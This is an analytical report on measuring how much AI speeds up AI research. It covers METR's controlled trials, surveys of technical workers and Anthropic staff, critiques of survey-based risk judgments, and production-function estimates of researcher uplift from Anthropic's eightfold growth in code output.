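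Even so, 20% is not an upper limit. The calculation accounts only for gains like those in the data, but one developer described a tenfold speedup on the tasks they withheld, which take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Such tasks may be rare, and developers may exaggerate how much AI would help. We can't tell from the trial how common these tasks are, because developers kept them out of it.

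To get around the problem, METR has considered making trials shorter and paying participants more, which might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. It has also considered randomly assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. That would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but people who refuse to do half their work without AI are unlikely to agree to do all of it that way. METR's next trial instead gave everyone the same task and access to AI.

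### Comparing two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data.) Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 (8/4.4).

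This design avoids the main problems of the late-2025 trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to refuse to take part. METR chooses the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. Counting a person's active time also makes it easier to account for agents that run while the person does something else, though it leaves out the cost of running them and any delay while the person waits.

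The drawback is that the result is only a gain relative to Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 would have made people twice as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 did not help at all, Fable 5 would have made them only 1.8 times as fast. The pilot's result is consistent with either case, and the difference matters for a takeoff model whose baseline has no AI.

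In principle, METR could compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the speedups together. It would still need one comparison with no AI. The early-2025 trial can't serve as that comparison, because its participants fixed bugs in their own projects instead of optimizing a training script. Every comparison would have to use the same task and measure the time to reach a similar level of performance, and the final estimate would combine the errors from all of them.

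That level of performance matters because progress on a task often slows down. Suppose people with the older model make a script 2.8 times faster after 4.4 hours and 3 times faster after eight. If people with the newer model make it 3 times faster in 4.4 hours, the speedup is 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4), even though their script is only 7% faster than the older group's was at 4.4 hours. A company that would have stopped after 4.4 hours with either model would get a script that is 7% faster but save no time.

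Optimizing a script also has a clear score, which suits AI. The 1.8 figure comes from work closer to AI research than anything in the open-source trials, but it covers only one task in that research.

### What a trial can feed into a takeoff model

A trial supplies a task speedup, which an analyst can convert to researcher uplift by adding two other numbers. Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. Let g be the speedup on coding, c the share of working time that coding took before AI, and σ the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of output. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, their uplift is

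U = [c·g^(σ−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0, this becomes the fixed-list formula for a task that takes up a fraction c of the time. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and g is 1.22, the returning developers' speedup, the uplift is 1.10 with σ at 0 and 1.11 with σ at 2, so the elasticity barely matters. If the coding speedup is 5, the same two elasticities give uplifts of 1.67 and 3. As AI speeds up coding more, the uplift depends more on the elasticity, which has to be estimated from evidence other than a trial of coding alone.

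The statistical uncertainty also carries over to researcher uplift, which would be 0.96 or 1.23 at the two ends of the returning developers' interval, with half the time spent on coding and σ at 0. Selection effects add to this uncertainty, and because of them the true uplift is probably higher than these estimates. An analyst could use the figures as a rough estimate for open-source developers at the end of 2025, but not for staff at an AI company in late 2026. An analyst could also use them to check whether a method based on surveys or transcripts gives sensible results for the same developers.

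Trials reveal much less about the automated task fraction. Suppose a trial finds that a set of tasks takes 20% less time with AI. In the fixed-list formula, where AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, this means that

(1 − f) + f/s = 0.8.

If a trial finds that AI cuts the total time by 20%, AI might have done a fifth of the work instantly, made two fifths of it twice as fast, or made all of it 1.25 times as fast. The automated fraction could therefore be 20%, 40% or 100%. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to record which parts of each task the AI did and how long those parts take without AI.

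METR's screen recordings from early 2025 provide some information about how much of the work was automated, since they show when developers were prompting AI, checking its output or writing code themselves. AI contributed to most of the tasks on which METR allowed it, yet those tasks took longer. Estimating the automated fraction from the time saved would therefore give a negative number.

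## Asking staff how much AI speeds them up

Surveys can cover work that trials leave out, such as planning, supervising colleagues and long open-ended projects. They cost little, and AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. But respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without AI, and their guesses depend on what the surveyor asks them to imagine.

### Choosing the question

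A question like "How much more productive does AI make you?" leaves respondents to decide what to compare and what counts as productive. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

times as long without it. The academic could truthfully report a gain of 3.9x in speed and almost no gain in the value of the week's work.

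Some questions bear on the progress multiplier and others on the automated task fraction.

| Question | What it measures | Input it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| How long would last week's work have taken without AI? | Uplift on new tasks | Progress multiplier, probably as an overestimate |
| How long would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work of equal value? | Value uplift | Progress multiplier |
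| What fraction of that value would you have delivered without AI? | Value uplift, as a reciprocal | Progress multiplier |
| How many people like you, without AI, would it take to replace you? | The extra staff that AI is worth | Progress multiplier, after allowing for the cost of coordinating more people |
| How much of your work do you use AI for? | The share of work in which AI plays any part | Automated task fraction, as an upper limit on use |
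| Could AI replace a junior researcher? | Whether AI can do the whole of one job | Automated task fraction, as capability |

A percentage can describe either the uplift from AI or the share of work AI does. If someone would have delivered 50% of last month's value without AI, their value uplift is 2, but AI did not necessarily do half of their work.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers it relatively useless to ask staff how much slower last week's work would have been without AI, or what share of the work AI does. Neither question accounts for how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. That is a good reason not to use the answers directly as a speedup multiplier, although takeoff models that use the fraction of tasks AI does as an input still need the answer to the second question.

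METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they are closer to being experts on the value of AI tools. Redwood Research would prefer to survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. These employees are less likely to misread the question, but their existing forecasts may influence their answers. Redwood would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey and ask the same questions at every AI company.

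Even accurate answers from individuals would not be enough to work out how much AI speeds up a whole company. A fivefold speedup for one team adds little if other teams can't use its results any faster. Individual answers also leave out changes in how the company organises its work and any research that AI does on its own.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR asked 349 technical workers several of these questions between February and April 2026. The group included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months.

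METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to match last month's work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

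The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people use AI for extra low-value tasks, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. One possible reason is that some respondents may have thought about speed even when asked about value. METR's impression is that respondents commonly think in terms of speed.

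The wording also affected answers to value questions that should have agreed. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half as much in one month, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, since several people lose time coordinating, but did not clearly find this. If the answers applied to staff at an AI company, Redwood Research's formula would convert an uplift of 1.4 to a progress multiplier of about 1.14, and an uplift of 2 to about 1.31.

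METR also used the overlap between questions to find careless answers. It gave each respondent points for inconsistencies and removed anyone with more than five. Respondents got one point if their answers to the months and copies questions differed by a factor of three, and a second if they differed by a factor of ten. They got at least three points for reporting a clear gain on one measure and a clear loss on another, or for claiming more experience with coding agents than with AI tools in general. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to far more than 100%. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents, and about a third had no points.

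These checks can detect random answers and misread questions, but not sincere overestimates. Someone who believes that AI doubles their output, when it actually raises it by a fifth, can answer "two months", "two copies" and "half" without contradiction.

METR also asked respondents one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents therefore believed the multiplier had grown by about half in a year and expected it to grow by only a quarter in the next.

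METR notes that the 1.3x estimate for March 2025 fits what developers in its early-2025 trial believed at the time. But the trial found that AI slowed them down, so the agreement suggests only that people remember their old beliefs consistently.

### The lowest and highest answers

METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR suggests that knowing about its early-2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less free to move to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff were more realistic, which would mean the other groups' answers are too high.

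Differences in who chose to respond could also contribute to the difference in results. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, compared with a much higher share of its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may be more willing to finish a long survey for a stranger, whereas METR's staff had other reasons to take part. A group with fewer enthusiasts would report a lower median even if everyone judged their own gain accurately.

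METR also informally reviewed the seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more, and none of their cases clearly supports a tenfold gain in value. METR found public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described feats that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

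METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's professional networks and X. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains, so a sample with fewer heavy users would probably have had lower medians. The results describe technical workers interested in AI tools better than technical workers in general. They are also not a substitute for data on AI company staff, who may have better models and do different work. METR wants to repeat the survey inside the major AI companies.

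To check people's answers, METR asked how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of salary, which suggests that respondents value the tools highly. But METR considers this weak evidence about productivity. The salary figures were an AI model's estimates, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Most of the value of employees' extra work also goes to their employer rather than to them. OpenAI avoided this last problem with its question about giving up team members for access to agents, which measures what the tools are worth to the team.

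### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff repeatedly, with varying methods.

| Date | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Median about 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff voting in informal Slack polls | Average about 12x |

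In the August 2025 survey, staff said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Both figures could be true, since the fixed-list formula gives a total speedup of 1.5 if f is 0.6 and AI makes that part of the work 2.25 times faster. But a takeoff modeler who treated 60% as the share of work that AI had fully automated would get a speedup of 2.5.

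The next two surveys appeared in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Anthropic ran the first for Claude Opus 4.5 and the second for Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). The median answer was the same in both. In the second survey, the 16 respondents gave answers from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.5x. Removing a single answer of 8x would lower that mean to about 2.2x.

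The March 2026 poll was larger and had a clearer comparison. Anthropic says the median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been with no AI, counting only projects they would have pursued anyway. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, gives more detail on the method.

Limiting the question to projects that would have gone ahead anyway should exclude work that people took on only because AI made it easy, but people also change what they do within a project. A researcher who would have studied the same training method anyway may now run 20 small experiments instead of five and count them all as output. Respondents may also take "output" to mean code and charts rather than useful findings. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4x, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases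 or the details of the question.

When Anthropic first published the 4x figure, it did not make clear what the figure measured. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone at the company work four times faster. Its low-confidence guess was 1.55x for technical staff as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering. It also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

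If Redwood believed the 4x figure from the poll, it would expect AI to match human researchers at AI research in about 2.5 years instead of five. Anthropic drew a less dramatic conclusion from the same number. It estimated that the productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40x, before overall progress doubled. Redwood's formula requires only about 5.3x for that doubling, and Redwood understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. One way to reconcile these views is that the poll's 4x reflected staff's general impression of AI's usefulness, not the productivity multiplier in anyone's model.

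### Where the 12x figure comes from

Anthropic staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The figure, which Cotra cited in November 2026, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and researchers. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

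An average is a poor summary of such votes. If eight people vote for 5x and two vote for 40x, the mean is 12x, but the median is 5x and the geometric mean is 7.6x. The people who vote in an informal poll may also be those most impressed by the model.

The speedup that staff report in their own work is also closer to uplift on new tasks than to researcher uplift. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If some of those extra experiments are Cadillac tasks, they raise the reported speedup more than they raise the value of the research.

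Cotra notes that the 12x matches surprisingly well with a separate estimate of about 10x, which she made from the growth of Anthropic's capabilities. This match is weaker support than it seems, because her 10x is a researcher uplift, while the polls were about each person's speed at their own work. If the polls overstate researcher uplift by a factor of two, the comparable figure is 6x. Cotra also says the true figure could be substantially above or below 10x, so her estimate could also be consistent with 6x.

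Changes in wording and respondents could explain part of the rise from 1.5x to 12x in 14 months, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it. AI probably helped Anthropic's staff much more in October 2026 than a year earlier, although the surveys give only a rough idea of how much.

### Asking whether AI could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic also used the 16-person survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on staff opinions about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, or "L4", within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

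METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this use of the survey. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen that option, the survey could not have established that the risk was very low. METR suggests adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

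The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that their answers would help it decide whether the model had reached "ASL-4", a tier of its safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommends neutral wording but considers the framing a smaller problem than the missing options.

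Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but following up only on high answers can bias the result even without pressure. Nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, though some may have answered too low because they imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic intended.

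Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from its updated review because Anthropic was expected to correct the error.

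METR's broader objection is that a "no" could rule out full automation of AI research without ruling out a high progress multiplier. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction of research.

A "no" also gives little information about the automated task fraction. Suppose an entry-level researcher spends 95% of the week on tasks that AI can do. AI still can't replace that person because of the other 5%, so the answer is "no", as it would be if the fraction were 20%. To measure the fraction, a survey should ask respondents to divide a typical week from before AI into tasks and judge separately whether AI can do each one. The replacement question is more useful when the fraction is close to 100%, because a reliable "yes" would mean that AI could do all the work of that job.

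METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence outside the survey, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It was more cautious about later models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

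### Discounting the answers

Developers in the early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84. An analyst could correct self-reports from elsewhere by assuming that people there overestimate their gains by the same amount, though that amount can be defined in more than one way.

The developers thought that tasks took 20% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.25, but the tasks took 19% more time, a speedup of 0.84. The analyst could divide every reported speedup by about 1.5, the ratio of these two speedups, or subtract 0.41, the difference between them. The analyst could also add 39 percentage points to the time each respondent implies. A reported 4x speedup implies that tasks take 25% of their former time, and adding 39 points makes it 64%, a speedup of about 1.6.

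| Reported speedup | Divide by 1.5 | Subtract 0.41 | Add 39 points of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 3.6x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.0x | 11.6x | 2.1x |

All three methods reproduce the trial's result, but they adjust a reported 12x speedup to anywhere from 2.1x to 11.6x. The time method cannot give more than about 2.6x, however large the true speedup is. To choose between the methods, an analyst would need both perceived and measured speedups from several groups that benefited from AI to different degrees. METR knows of only one study with both for the same people and the same measure, the early-2025 trial itself.

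The size of the gap is also uncertain. Across the trial's 95% confidence interval for the measured effect, the ratio ranges from about 1.3 to 1.7.

The gap is probably also different at an AI company in late 2026. The trial's 16 open-source developers had much weaker tools, and they estimated how AI had affected the time their tasks took. Anthropic's March respondents estimated their output across whole projects, so even those who judged time accurately could have overrated the value of extra work, such as ten more charts. Anthropic's staff may also rate the product more generously because they help to build and sell it.

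Some respondents may already have lowered their estimates to allow for bias. If METR's staff did this because they knew about the trial, dividing their answers by 1.5 would correct for the same bias twice. People's estimates also aren't always higher than those from an outside method. In METR's transcript analysis, several staff members gave lower estimates than the AI judge, whose estimates were probably too high.

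Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments, but this doesn't tell us how much to reduce survey estimates in general, because part of the difference may be real improvement in AI. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

After the problems with its second trial, METR (2026) said it was still optimistic about surveys with carefully chosen questions. METR hopes to survey the same people again to compare the 2.5x they predicted for March 2027 with what they report then. That would test their forecasts against their later beliefs, but not against their actual output. METR also suggests asking people what they would accept in exchange for losing AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them.

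An AI company could estimate how much to discount its own staff's reports of AI speedup by randomly withholding AI from a small share of their tasks, timing the work, and asking the same people how much they thought AI had helped. This experiment would have the same problem as METR's late-2025 trial if staff left out the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

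## Estimating researcher uplift from code output

Code records can help estimate researcher uplift without relying on people's beliefs about their own speed. The best-known figure for code per person comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged eight times as many lines per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines.

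*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes another organisation that struggled to interpret such growth. Its AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. An employee was sure that AI had added something but could not put a value on it. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

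In the July 2026 note for METR, Kwa calculates what Anthropic's eightfold figure would imply if new lines of code were as useful as old ones, and then considers how much less useful they might be.

### From code to research

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. Kwa starts with the simplest common one, Cobb-Douglas:

Y = q^c · r^(1−c).

Y is a researcher's output, q is the amount of code they write, and r is the amount of everything else they produce, such as plans, analysis and explanations to colleagues. All three are measured relative to their values before AI, so each starts at 1. The exponent c is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it to 0.5, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable.

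Under this function, researchers do best to keep dividing their time in the same way, however fast coding becomes. An hour of coding produces more code, but each extra line is worth less, and the two effects cancel out. If AI helps only with code, r stays at 1. With M for the growth in code, researcher uplift is

U = M^c = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

This is higher than the fixed-list formula's limit of 2 for AI that does half the work, because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The function still assumes steeply diminishing returns. After an eightfold increase, an extra line adds only about 35% as much value as it did before AI.

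### Allowing for different elasticities

Cobb-Douglas fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. The constant-elasticity production function, or CES, allows other values:

Y = [c·q^ρ + (1 − c)·r^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

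Code output depends on both speed and time. If g is the speedup on coding, then M equals g times the share of time spent coding after AI, divided by c. If researchers choose the most productive split, this becomes

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

The same assumption gives the formula for U that converts a trial's coding speedup to researcher uplift. With M = 8 and c = 0.5, the two equations determine g and U for each elasticity. Kwa's results are below.

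| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup g | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If researchers produce about eight times as much code with AI, the estimated coding speedup varies enormously with σ, which measures how easily code and other research work can substitute for each other, but the estimated uplift barely changes. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times faster to produce eight times the code. But each unit of speedup also adds less to uplift, because other work limits research progress. If they are substitutes, researchers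 produce part of the extra code by spending more hours on it, so the speedup is smaller, but each unit of it adds more to uplift.

The cancellation depends on the size of the increase. For elasticities near 1, changing σ changes the logarithm of U by approximately

c(1 − c) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when M is e² ≈ 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If code output reached 20 times its old level, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts of about 3.4 and 6.0, so an analyst would need to know the elasticity much more precisely than at 8.

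Kwa therefore prefers to estimate uplift from code output rather than from the coding speedup. Code output is more informative because it also reflects how researchers chose to divide their time, which depends on how much they value extra code.

### What eightfold growth rules out

If code and other work were strict complements (σ = 0), code output could not have grown eightfold. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could only double their other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

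An elasticity of 0.3 is possible but implausible, since it requires coding to be 114 times faster and researchers to spend less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week coding. Kwa thinks the true speedup is below 23 times and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. This is evidence against setting the elasticity to zero, as METR's small timelines model does, at least between coding and other research work.

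However, the inference holds only if researchers divide their time well. A commenter on Kwa's note points out that someone confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code. The eightfold figure alone isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing code for a large training run. Kwa's second model therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts. It assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that the two kinds of code are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The model still combines coding as a whole with other work using a Cobb-Douglas function.

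If researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, then producing eight times as many lines overall requires AI to make low-stakes code 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Researchers then shift time towards high-stakes code, which is now the bottleneck, and end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The combined code is worth about 6.2 times as much as before, and the square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.49.

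Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, and calculates uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66 over that range. The calculation is slightly inconsistent, because the weights in its formula for the value of code match those in its formula for how researchers divide their time only when the split is equal. Using matching weights changes the range to 2.40 to 2.76, so the conclusion still holds.

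### Wordier code

AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI. They added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per completed pull request when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a true increase of about 4.4 times. With that figure, the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 (1.92 to 2.06 with matching weights).

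The 1.83 comes from much older models, and some of the extra lines may have added useful features or tests. Kwa also argues that wordiness can't explain most of the increase at Anthropic because of when it happened. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer Claude models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But if all of the first 2.5-fold increase had been padding, the true increase would be only 3.2 times, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8.

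*Why does GPT write 5x more code than Claude?*, an analysis signed "Fable", gives some outside support to the claim that Claude has not become wordier. It compares the length of different models' solutions to the same programming tasks. The median for Claude models fell from about 240 lines with Opus 4.1 to about 130 with Opus 4.8. The median for OpenAI's models rose with each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, reaching 968 lines, and comments did not account for the difference. Line counts from Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore not comparable, and a company's code output could multiply as soon as it switched model suppliers.

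One commenter on Kwa's note guessed that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, or 50% to 100% more with unnecessary tests and instruction files included. A reply gave a wider range of 25% to 150% more lines. People may tidy up product code more carefully than experiment code, so the percentage of extra lines could be higher in research.

Apart from length, redundancy and early removal can also make a new line of code worth less than an old one. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that human and AI pull requests were similar on traditional measures such as the number of lines added, but the AI code scored 1.87 times as high on a measure of redundancy. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added,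 compared with 4.1% for people, and the median time to removal was three days for agents and 34 for people. Early removal would reduce the eightfold figure very little, since more than 90% of the functions and classes added by each group survived.

Measured code output can vary widely depending on how a company counts changed lines. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000 in 30 days, a net gain of 2,000, with all the code written by Claude (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rewriting code can be valuable, so the net figure may greatly understate that month's work, but the gross figure counts a line again each time Claude replaces it.

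Lines of code also grow faster than other measures of output. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that when open-source projects new to AI tools adopted coding agents, they added 77% more lines a month but made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes). The average commit therefore added about 30% more lines. In projects that already used AI code editors, adopting agents had no clear effect on either number.

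### Code that adds little to research

Researchers also write code that does something new but barely helps their research, including code for Cadillac tasks. Under Cobb-Douglas, the latest lines are already worth only about 35% of the old value, so only code worth less than that needs a further discount. Kwa considers a large discount plausible if AI speeds people up more than 20-fold on code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

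If researchers spent half their working time coding before AI, uplift is below 2 when useful code has increased less than fourfold. For that to be true, wordiness and useless code would have to account for more than half of the lines merged today. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks this could well be the case. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and code with very little value inflates the line count by another factor of two, the real increase is about 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure.

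A different problem, raised by a commenter, is that much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code. That code can earn Anthropic money without speeding up research. Suppose research and products each accounted for half of the old code, and research code has since tripled while product code has grown 13-fold. Total code would then be eight times its old level, but the uplift for researchers would be √3, or about 1.7.

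Another commenter, who uses agents to build products, says good ideas are now the main constraint. The commenter can test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, extra code for testing ideas would add less than Kwa's model assumes.

Rush also worries about whose code the figure covers. Anthropic's average includes everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months. If sales staff start writing small programs, they may pull the average down, and if occasional contributors stop, the average rises. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to have distorted the figure much.

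Using the average increase in code can also exaggerate uplift if the increase is uneven. Suppose nine people write four times as much code as before and a tenth person writes 44 times as much. The formula gives an uplift of 2 for each of the nine and 6.6 for the tenth, so the average uplift across all ten is about 2.5. Applying the formula to the average increase in code, which is eightfold, gives 2.83 instead.

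### Coding for its own sake

Kwa's models overestimate uplift if researchers code more than their work needs, whether for fun or because merged code is an easy way to show progress. Suppose AI makes coding five times faster and the elasticity is 1. Researchers would do best to keep spending half their time on code, for an uplift of √5, or about 2.2. If they spend 80% of their time on it instead, code output rises to 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times its old level, but their other work falls to 0.2/0.5 = 40% of what it was. The uplift is then √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8.

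An analyst who assumed that these researchers divided their time well would infer from the same data an elasticity of nearly 2 and an uplift of about 2.9. Time records would not reveal the mistake, because they don't show whether another division would have been better. Kwa expects poor division of time to become a bigger problem as AI gets faster, but considers it a secondary cause of the rise in code.

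### The share of time that coding took

The result is also sensitive to c, which is estimated from people's impressions. If coding took 40% of researchers' time before AI, the simple formula gives 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 instead of 2.83, and if it took one third, the formula gives 2. The table combines different values of c with three figures for the growth in useful code: the raw count, the count corrected for wordiness, and Rush's lower figure.

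| Coding's share of time before AI | 8x code | 4.4x code | 2.5x code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The share of time spent coding probably differs between jobs. Someone who maintains training infrastructure may have spent most of the week coding, while a senior researcher may have spent most of it reading results and talking to colleagues. An estimate for research staff therefore needs both the share of time they spent coding and the growth in their code output.

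These figures all assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it also makes other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The eightfold figure is probably also out of date, since Kwa extrapolates the trend to more than tenfold by the end of June 2026. Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. A value somewhat below 2 also seems quite possible, because moderate wordiness and a coding share of 40% would be enough to produce it.

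### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could measure how wordy AI-written code is with an experiment proposed in the comments on Kwa's note. Anthropic would take large samples of AI-written and human-written code and have an AI delete as many lines as possible from each without changing what the code does. If the AI-written code shrank to 50% of its length and the human-written code to 90%, the AI-written code would be 1.8 times as wordy. Doing this separately for research and product code would show whether the same correction fits both.

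Anthropic could measure how much code people keep by using two metrics from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions. Its "code survival rate" is the share of an agent's finished lines that the person commits unchanged. Its "coding efficiency" also counts lines the agent wrote and later replaced. Neither metric tracks code after the commit, so Anthropic would have to follow the code for longer to see whether anyone used it in an experiment or a training run.

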